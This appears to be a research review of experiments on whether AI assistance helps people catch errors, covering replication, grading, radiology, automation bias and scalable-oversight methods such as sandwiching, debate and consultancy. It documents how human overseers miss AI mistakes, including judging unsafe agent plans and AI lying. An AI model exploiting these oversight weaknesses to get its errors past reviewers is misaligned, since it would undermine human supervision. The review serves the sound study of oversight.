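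The result for recall, the share of known errors that a team found, is less clear than the result for the number of major errors. On average, teams with and without ChatGPT missed about 85% of the known errors in the study they checked. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that the share missed was 4 percentage points higher for teams with ChatGPT than for unaided teams, but the uncertainty range runs from 5 points lower to 14 points higher. This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not help teams much with finding errors, and weaker evidence that it made them worse at it.

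ChatGPT also gave no measurable benefit on the other tasks, so the experiment does not show that it helps more with producing work than with checking it. Some of those tasks left little room for improvement. The organisers had chosen results that they could reproduce with only small adjustments, and nearly all the unaided teams reproduced them. Every unaided team also proposed at least one good robustness check.

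### Why ChatGPT may have failed to help

People in the teams with ChatGPT may have felt less responsible for finding errors themselves. Everyone became a co-author of the paper however well their team did, so participants had little to lose by relying on ChatGPT. But the teams that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors, though the groups were too small to rule out chance.

In later focus groups, researchers from these teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but on average their teams took slightly longer than unaided teams to reproduce the results. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the speedup they described. The developers in METR's study also overestimated how much time AI saved them. Focus group participants said they used ChatGPT for small jobs, such as writing routine code and finding files, but still needed their own expertise to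 notice subtle errors.

The teams led by ChatGPT did badly at finding errors mainly because they missed many, not because they raised more false alarms. Even so, a system that can reproduce 37% of results might be useful for a first pass, so that people could concentrate on the studies where it failed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing one study costs about $365 at leading economics journals. In 2024, a first pass by ChatGPT would not have saved much work, because people had to spend hours passing it files and instructions. Current AI agents can run code and search through files on their own, so we can learn little from the experiment about what they could do.

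### Teachers were slower to correct a harsh mark from an AI

People may also examine a judgement differently when they know it came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* The experimenters told each teacher that a student's exercise had already been marked 5 out of 10 by either a colleague or an AI, chosen at random. The teachers then marked the exercise themselves.

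The mark was always wrong by three points. In half the cases it was too harsh, because the student had answered four of the five parts correctly and deserved 8. In the other half it was too lenient, because the student had answered only one part correctly and deserved 2. Teachers could easily work out the correct mark from a list showing which answers were right.

| Average distance from the correct mark | Told a colleague gave the mark | Told an AI gave the mark |
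|---|---|---|
| First mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| First mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh first mark less fully if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, which is 22% of the average error when the mark was labeled as human. When the first mark was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference.

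The label's effect was small compared with the errors that remained under both labels. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still gave marks almost halfway between the correct mark and the wrong one. They may have stayed close to the first number they saw, or they may have disagreed about how many points each answer deserved. Because every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't separate these explanations or show whether an AI suggestion makes marking better or worse than no suggestion.

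Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as more competent. That is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations. They also gave these ratings after deciding on their mark, so they may partly have been justifying it. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

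An AI can lead people to make less effort even when they trust it too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they also tried less hard when the AI was confident.

### Peer reviewers who write with AI say less about data

Before a journal publishes a study, other researchers review it, usually without an answer key or a day set aside to check the code. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined how AI has affected peer review at the management journal *Organization Science*. They ran AI-detection software on 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026.

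By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews showed some sign of AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits, and counted words related to different topics. Reviews written with AI used more words related to theory and fewer related to data, with shifts of about a quarter of a standard deviation for a fully AI-written review. They were about as long as other reviews but much harder to read.

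Less attention to data could matter, since the errors in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment were in data and code. But word counts are a crude measure of checking, because a reviewer can identify a fatal flaw in one sentence or mention the data repeatedly without finding anything wrong. The software also detects only AI-written text. Some reviewers may have found the problems themselves and asked an AI to write them up, while others may have used an AI to look for problems and written the review themselves. Nobody counted the real errors in the manuscripts, so the study can't show whether AI helped reviewers find them.

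AI-written reviews had no measurable effect on whether the journal rejected a manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were probably ignoring these reviews and relying on their own judgement or on other reviewers.

Editors also had more manuscripts to judge, with submissions 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. AI-assisted writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected about 70% of the manuscripts with mostly AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI writing. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same authors, the amount of AI writing no longer predicted the decision, so using AI didn't necessarily make the research worse.

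*Organization Science* handled its extra submissions by recruiting more editors, whereas the software company that He and colleagues studied let more work through without human review. The number of deputy editors, who screen submissions first, rose from six to eleven, and the number of active senior editors rose from about 30 to 60. The average senior editor's workload therefore stayed level or fell, but some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The editors are all volunteers, so the journal may struggle to keep adding them if submissions continue to rise.

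## Why does help with checking fall short, and which designs make it work?

An AI's comments can mislead a reviewer into accepting a false alarm, or into overlooking an error because the AI didn't mention it. Both are forms of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that psychologists call the first a commission error and the second an omission error.

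### Experienced readers also follow wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms next to ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave, since these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones.

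Anchoring may be one cause. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay too close to it, as the Greek teachers may have done with the suggested marks. Anchoring can also affect patients' care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of patients received drugs they didn't need.

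Omission errors are harder to study because good software misses few cancers. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore chose 60 cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark. Twenty readers who saw the software's marks found only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers had 19 other readers look at the same cases without the marks. Those readers found significantly more, and the difference was largest for the cancers that the software had missed. However, the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random.

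Newer AI can have the same effect. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) had ten readers from the British screening service read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But they did better on 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, clearing 39% instead of 21%. The AI gave each marked area a suspicion score, so a low score may have reassured them. They may also have become less willing to call women back in the second round for some other reason.

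These results seem to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave an AI too little weight, but both could be true. People who can't tell good advice from bad may ignore some of the good advice and follow some of the bad. Raising or lowering their trust in the AI would then reduce one mistake and increase the other.

### People solving puzzles adopted wrong answers and felt more confident

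In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Across their three experiments at the Wharton School, 1,372 people solved puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, on others.

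In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without it.

The 80% figure overstates how many people gave up their own judgement, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Participants whose AI was wrong about half the time still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without AI. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible.

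In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Their accuracy rose from 31% to 46% when the AI was wrong, and from 42% to 64% when they worked without AI. Incentives and feedback made people think harder, but a wrong answer from the AI still lowered their accuracy at least as much as it did in the control group.

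All of these participants were solving problems rather than reviewing finished work, and a reviewer whose job is to find mistakes may be more suspicious. But the puzzles were short enough to check an answer in a minute or two, which is rarely true of a legal brief or a large code change.

A follow-up, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that wrong advice made people less likely to admit they didn't know, even when they had a financial reason to be accurate. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect of a mostly reliable AI remains untested.

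### Marks change where people look

Reviewers may miss errors the AI hasn't marked because they spend less time on the rest of the work. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious parts of a mammogram and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately. The study used 12 radiologists and 150 cases, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. A narrower search saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but reviewers may do worse when the AI has missed something, and an overall gain can hide that loss. In Tufano and colleagues' study, programmers commented on fewer lines when they started from GPT-4's review, and they gained nothing overall.

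Marking possible problems doesn't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible nodules. When a box was in the right place, they looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs. All three read the X-rays with boxes first, so some of the extra time may have come from unfamiliarity.

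The three radiologists responded very differently to missing boxes. On 12 images, a nodule had no box even in the session with boxes. One radiologist found eight of these nodules in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. The other two found slightly more with boxes. The one who did worse was by far the fastest reader. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but an average could easily hide this kind of difference.

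### People and AI can miss the same errors

An AI adds most when it catches what people miss. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. The AI programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist caught 16 of those, but both radiologists missed the other eight.

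This kind of study can't count the errors that everyone misses, so shared errors are easy to underestimate. Both radiologists and all three programs had called 3,517 of the scans clear, and only the remaining 385 went to a further review.

Using several AI systems may not solve the problem. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in scientific papers, and every system missed the same seven. All the systems struggled when the error was something missing from the paper.

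AI help can also make people's judgements more alike. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used AI. Some of that rise could come from more of them being right. But if they agree because they all followed the same AI, a second reader is less likely to catch its mistakes. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 of them.

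### Busy reviewers can have good reasons to take shortcuts

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are flawed, and a tool flags 90% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |

The tool flags 90% of the flaws, but two out of three flags are false. If a reviewer takes five minutes to check an item properly, checking all the flagged items takes about 12 hours and uncovers up to 45 flaws, or one every 16 minutes. Checking the rest takes about 72 hours and uncovers at most five, or one every 14 hours. If catching a flaw isn't worth 14 hours of work, the reviewer has good reason to skip the unflagged items.

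After a run of false alarms, the reviewer may also stop checking the flagged items properly. Suppose a reviewer who only glances at each item spots 60% of real flaws and never mistakes a sound item for a flawed one. The reviewer then spots 27 of the 45 flagged flaws. Of the other 113 flagged items, only 18 are flawed, so a reviewer who dismisses them will be right 84% of the time.

Both shortcuts save time, but a reviewer who takes both finds only 27 of the 50 flaws, a recall of 54%. Someone without the tool who glanced at all 1,000 items would find 30. A tool with 90% recall can therefore lower a reviewer's recall, even if the reviewer uses their time sensibly. The shortcuts are not sensible if a missed flaw could do serious harm, as a missed cancer can.

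People reading the unflagged items may also catch fewer flaws than the table suggests. Flaws make up 5% of all items but only 0.6% of the unflagged ones. When targets are that rare, people may stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

Some flags are also much less reliable than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 3% of the leading AI systems' general criticisms of error-free papers were clearly false, compared with 30% of their mathematical criticisms in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical criticisms probably take longer to check, so a reviewer could spend a lot of time disproving the false ones.

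The harm from extra false alarms can outweigh the benefit of catching a few more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models as overseers, with and without a detailed record of how the work had been done. For every 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the record cut missed errors from 7 to 0 but raised false alarms from 195 to 300. Including the record would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

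### Advice helps most when it is cheap to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their example, finding out whether a maze has a way through can take a long time, but if an AI draws a path, anyone can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. The person can accept the good paths and spend their effort on the mazes where the AI failed. Together, the person and the AI can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

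Most explanations help a person check an AI's answer less than a path drawn through a maze does. For example, an AI that calls a film review positive might highlight the words "wowed" and "engaging". The highlights show what influenced the AI, but the review may still end by calling the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to find out, which the AI was supposed to spare them.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. People and AI together beat either alone in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the explanations may have added nothing beyond the AI's answer and its confidence. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations on their own after the results had been published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

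Persuasive explanations can make people do worse by leading them to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted an AI more when it gave explanations, in one case regardless of how good the explanations were. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

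Help with checking is also difficult because verification often works in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way through, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, an AI can point to a bug and show how it makes a program fail, but it usually has no similarly simple way to show that a program is free of bugs. Verifiable explanations can therefore solve the problem of false flags but not that of missed errors.

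People may also feel reassured by checks that could not have revealed the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no obvious failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

### Evidence from the source helps, but people have to read it

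The simplest way to let people check advice is to attach its source. In the default judgment trial, law students who had quotes from the file were faster and raised far fewer false alarms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites another experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources.

Citations can also create a lot of reading, especially if they lead to whole documents instead of the relevant lines. A better display may not improve people's judgement, either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

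### Looking first works if people really look

If anchoring is the problem, reviewers could judge the work before seeing the AI's comments. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Melina Kunar tested this on students who searched mammograms for rare cancers. The students missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the software's marks than when the marks appeared immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. Letting them choose whether to see the marks was a poor safeguard, because they did so on only 34% of images.

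Knowing that help is coming can make the first search less careful. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of an image on their first look when they knew software would check it afterwards. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were told to look at the films normally before seeing the software's output, but they still missed more cancers. US regulators also required radiologists to look first during the years when older software gave them no measurable benefit.

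A system could make reviewers check the work themselves first by hiding the AI's comments until they have recorded a verdict. That would leave a record of what they found unaided, but it would save little time, since they would have to do a full review before getting any help.

### Prompts and warnings can improve judgement

Another approach is to make people stop and think before they accept the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, so choosing prompts by user ratings might lead to the wrong one. Fok and Weld warn that forced reflection can also slow people down and annoy them.

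Showing people the case for both answers has had mixed results. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias*, it made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. It also made their stated probabilities less accurate.

The evidence is better for warning people about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

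The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. The traffic light probably mattered more, because it showed doctors which advice to doubt, while a general accuracy figure could only raise or lower their trust overall. But the planted errors may have been easier for the other models to detect than natural ones. If all the models made the same mistake, the light might be green when the advice was wrong.

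### General training has done less than feedback

People may know that an AI makes mistakes and still miss a particular one. Doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did much worse with flawed advice, and experience only partly protected Dratsch's radiologists. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that taught people to be wary of AI as a source of information. Their general trust in AI fell, but false claims from an AI influenced their reasoning as much as before.

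Feedback on particular answers may help more. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected twice as many wrong answers when they had feedback and rewards, though the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Most reviewers are rarely told which errors they missed.

Planted errors could provide it. They would also make errors more common, and Becker and colleagues found that extra known targets helped people find the real ones. In the example with 1,000 items, adding 50 flawed items to the 860 unflagged ones would raise the share with flaws from 0.6% to 6%. If the reviewer found 30 of the 50, a manager could estimate that the reviewer was also missing about 40% of the real flaws, provided the planted ones were equally hard to find. Checking the extra items would take about four hours, and the reviewer would still have to read all the unflagged items, so the method makes sense only where a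 full review is worth the time.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes that people test the AI in the same way, by first establishing the right answer independently, then introducing one known error and seeing whether the AI finds it. This would show which kinds of flags people can trust, but nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves people's reviews.

### Dividing the work avoids some biases but creates new costs

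Reviewers can't anchor on advice they never see. Breast screening services have therefore tested AI as an independent reader in place of one of the two radiologists. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that in one trial this halved the number of independent readings by radiologists and found about as many cancers. But the number of cases sent for further discussion to settle disagreements rose by 38%. In another evaluation, total human readings fell by 41%, while these discussions rose by 11%.

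In an experiment from the same paper, a radiologist made the final decision after seeing a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. Radiologists had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a colleague (85.0%), because the AI's first opinions included more false alarms.

A service can also have people review the cases an AI flags and some of those it doesn't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme. If people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 17 to 21 of the agencies running the programme would meet their target for payment errors, depending on how many detectable errors the AI caught. If people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 to 27 agencies would meet it.

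Reviewers need to check a fairly large sample of unflagged items to judge whether the tool missed any flaws. If a reviewer checked 100 of the 860 unflagged items in the earlier example, the sample would have a 54% chance of containing none of the five flaws the tool missed.

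## What have experiments on supervising AI with assisted human judges found?

It is hard to test whether people can supervise an AI that is more capable than experts, because nobody can tell whether the resulting answers are right. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers with the AI's help, without consulting an expert, and the experts then grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians check it.

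Most experiments simplify this by using questions with known answers. Many then report only average accuracy, which can hide whether people caught the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, therefore also score people separately on the questions that the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and people are right on a share $q_1$ of those and a share $q_0$ of the rest, people's average accuracy is

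$$a\,q_1+(1-a)\,q_0$$

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. Help that raises people's accuracy when the AI is right ($q_1$) by 10 points and lowers their accuracy when it is wrong ($q_0$) by 20 improves average accuracy by 2.5 points, even though people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. As AI improves, $q_0$ counts for less in the average, but it still matters most to a supervisor.

### Early critiques helped people find planted flaws

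*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes an experiment in which people looked for flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some reviewers also saw up to eight critiques from a GPT-3-style model. In a third of the summaries, the writer had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw, and later checked whether reviewers had found it.

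Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The share of their criticisms that the writer considered valid barely changed (71% with critiques and 73% without). Most of the extra criticisms were minor, though reviewers also found more major and critical flaws. Reviewers had instructions to read only as much of the text as they needed, so those without critiques may have missed flaws that a full reading would have revealed.

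Saunders and colleagues also found that the models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. They had a model write two summaries, then chose the better one using either the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw or people's ratings of how serious the flaws in its critiques were. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and the gap did not clearly shrink with larger models. People who see only the critiques therefore miss some of the model's information about flaws.

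### People did better with an unreliable chatbot than either did alone

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested a simplified version of Cotra's proposal. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions on specialist subjects, and the other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words.

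| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Only four people's answers counted on each task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had outscored the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real supervisors would not have that feedback. Even so, when the group's combined vote gave 99% confidence in an exam answer, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

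A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests a less impressive explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They would then score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody noticed a mistake in the model's reasoning, but this would stop working once the model knew everything that people knew. People were less likely to be right after more than one exchange with the model, which fits this explanation, although they may also have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation fits the timed reading less well, because participants there asked the model for quotes and searched the story for them.

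Bowman and colleagues reported average accuracy, but not how many of the model's wrong answers people caught. People must have corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but they may have already known the right answers.

### Debate helped most when judges could not see the evidence

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Supporters hope false claims are harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

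The results have depended on what the judge can see. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read, and found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Parrish and colleagues (2022) let people see the text for a limited time, and found that single-turn debate did not help them answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

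Hiding the story lets experimenters give debaters more knowledge than the judge without needing an AI cleverer than people. A judge who can't read the story can still reject a false answer if the other debater quotes a line that contradicts it. These experiments test whether debate brings out evidence the judge lacks, not whether it helps someone judge work that they can see but find too difficult to follow, such as a long program. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence and not from better checking. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers could search the web themselves, and a one-round debate made no measurable difference to them, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong.

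Consultancy is also easy to beat, because a judge who always agrees with the adviser is right only half the time. Real AI systems choose their own answers and are usually right more often than that. A harder comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says there was no known published test in which human judges did better with another oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

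### Debate helped people judge disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both over three rounds, citing reference sources, and judges could question it.

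Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61% to 60%. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with debate but fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

Consultancy barely changed judges' average accuracy because its large gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The published figures imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. In a debate, one side is always wrong, and judges identified that side 70% of the time. People were therefore better at rejecting false arguments when they heard a debate than when they heard only one persuasive adviser.

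However, if judges responded in the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate on average than the debate judges were, even though they would accept 63% of the adviser's mistakes.

### People rarely caught the mistakes of an AI that was usually right

The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* tested this situation more directly. The AI gave its own answers, 75% of which were right, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so few participants could rely on what they already knew.

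In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. (One passage of the paper names GPT-4 instead.) Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the AI's 75%. The AI's original answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's questions, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI had switched to supporting the right answer. Only 40 people, about a fifth of all participants, clearly worked past the wrong answer themselves, by drawing out contradictions or piecing together the right answer from what the AI told them.

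Half of the participants first read the arguments described earlier for both answers. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the arguments helped significantly only on the questions that the AI had got wrong. That last finding came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm that such arguments help people detect mistakes.

The second experiment gave people more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes on research. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve average accuracy (73% with it and 74% without) or accuracy where GPT-4 was wrong. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to guide people's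 research usefully.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. They may have treated support for any of the answer's claims as support for its conclusion. Later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, also became more confident even when GPT-4 was wrong.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved people's scores closer to its own 75%, raising the lowest and reducing the highest, but ten people are too few to be sure.

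### Combining human and AI answers gained almost nothing

Jain and colleagues raised accuracy by using people's answers where their AI was unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same method on 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On the 952 questions in the final test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority view of several people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two according to their confidence gave 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the AI alone. That is a gain of about four questions, far too few to rule out chance.

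People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so using their answers on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy 8.9 percentage points above the AI's alone. The AI's confidence was a poor way to identify those questions, and on the deception questions it did not predict whether the AI was right.

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of assistance on the questions about which the AI was least confident:

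- **Two likely answers:** People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.
- **Subtasks:** The AI split each question into parts, and people answered the parts on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 on factual searches. On the deception questions, of which there were at most about 30, it was zero. The AI had made subtasks out of what a conversation was about, such as gardening, and none of them asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

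Showing judges the two likely answers therefore raised their average accuracy but did not clearly improve their detection of wrong answers. The effect of subtasks depended on whether the AI had asked the right questions.

### Suggested answers made people catch fewer AI mistakes

Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that experiment, then tested tasks closer to supervising AI, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether an AI is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. Others saw subtasks from Gemini, which had already answered the ones it was confident about.

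The published percentages imply these approximate results for every 1,000 items, taking the most common answer from three people as the human answer:

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got wrong | 347 | 366 |
| People right on those items, unaided | 127 | 132 |
| People right on those items, aided | 71 | 80 |
| Items the AI got right | 653 | 634 |
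| People right on those items, unaided | 498 | 493 |
| People right on those items, aided | 546 | 566 |

With Gemini's subtasks, people's average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but they were right on about 40% fewer of the items that Gemini got wrong. With Sonnet's candidate answers, average accuracy fell slightly, and the drop on items that Sonnet got wrong was even larger. In one set of detailed plans for AI agents, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they also mistook fewer safe plans for unsafe ones.

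Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of people may explain part of the change. The assistants also had no web search, although the AI had it when answering some of the factual questions alone. On one set of those questions, people's accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's help.

People often missed the right answer even when it was listed. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test about lying and 16% in one about emotional intelligence. People in the earlier experiment had favoured whichever answer came first, but order can't explain this result because the answers here were in random order. They were also shown without Sonnet's confidence. On one set of cultural questions, Gemini's subtasks left people little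 to do because it had filled in 96% of the answers.

Choosing between human and AI answers again did not help. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and methods, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Better selection could still improve the results a lot, because people and AI made different mistakes. With perfect selection, adding a person to either model would have helped more than adding the other model, reaching 78% to 79% accuracy on the test items compared with 75%.

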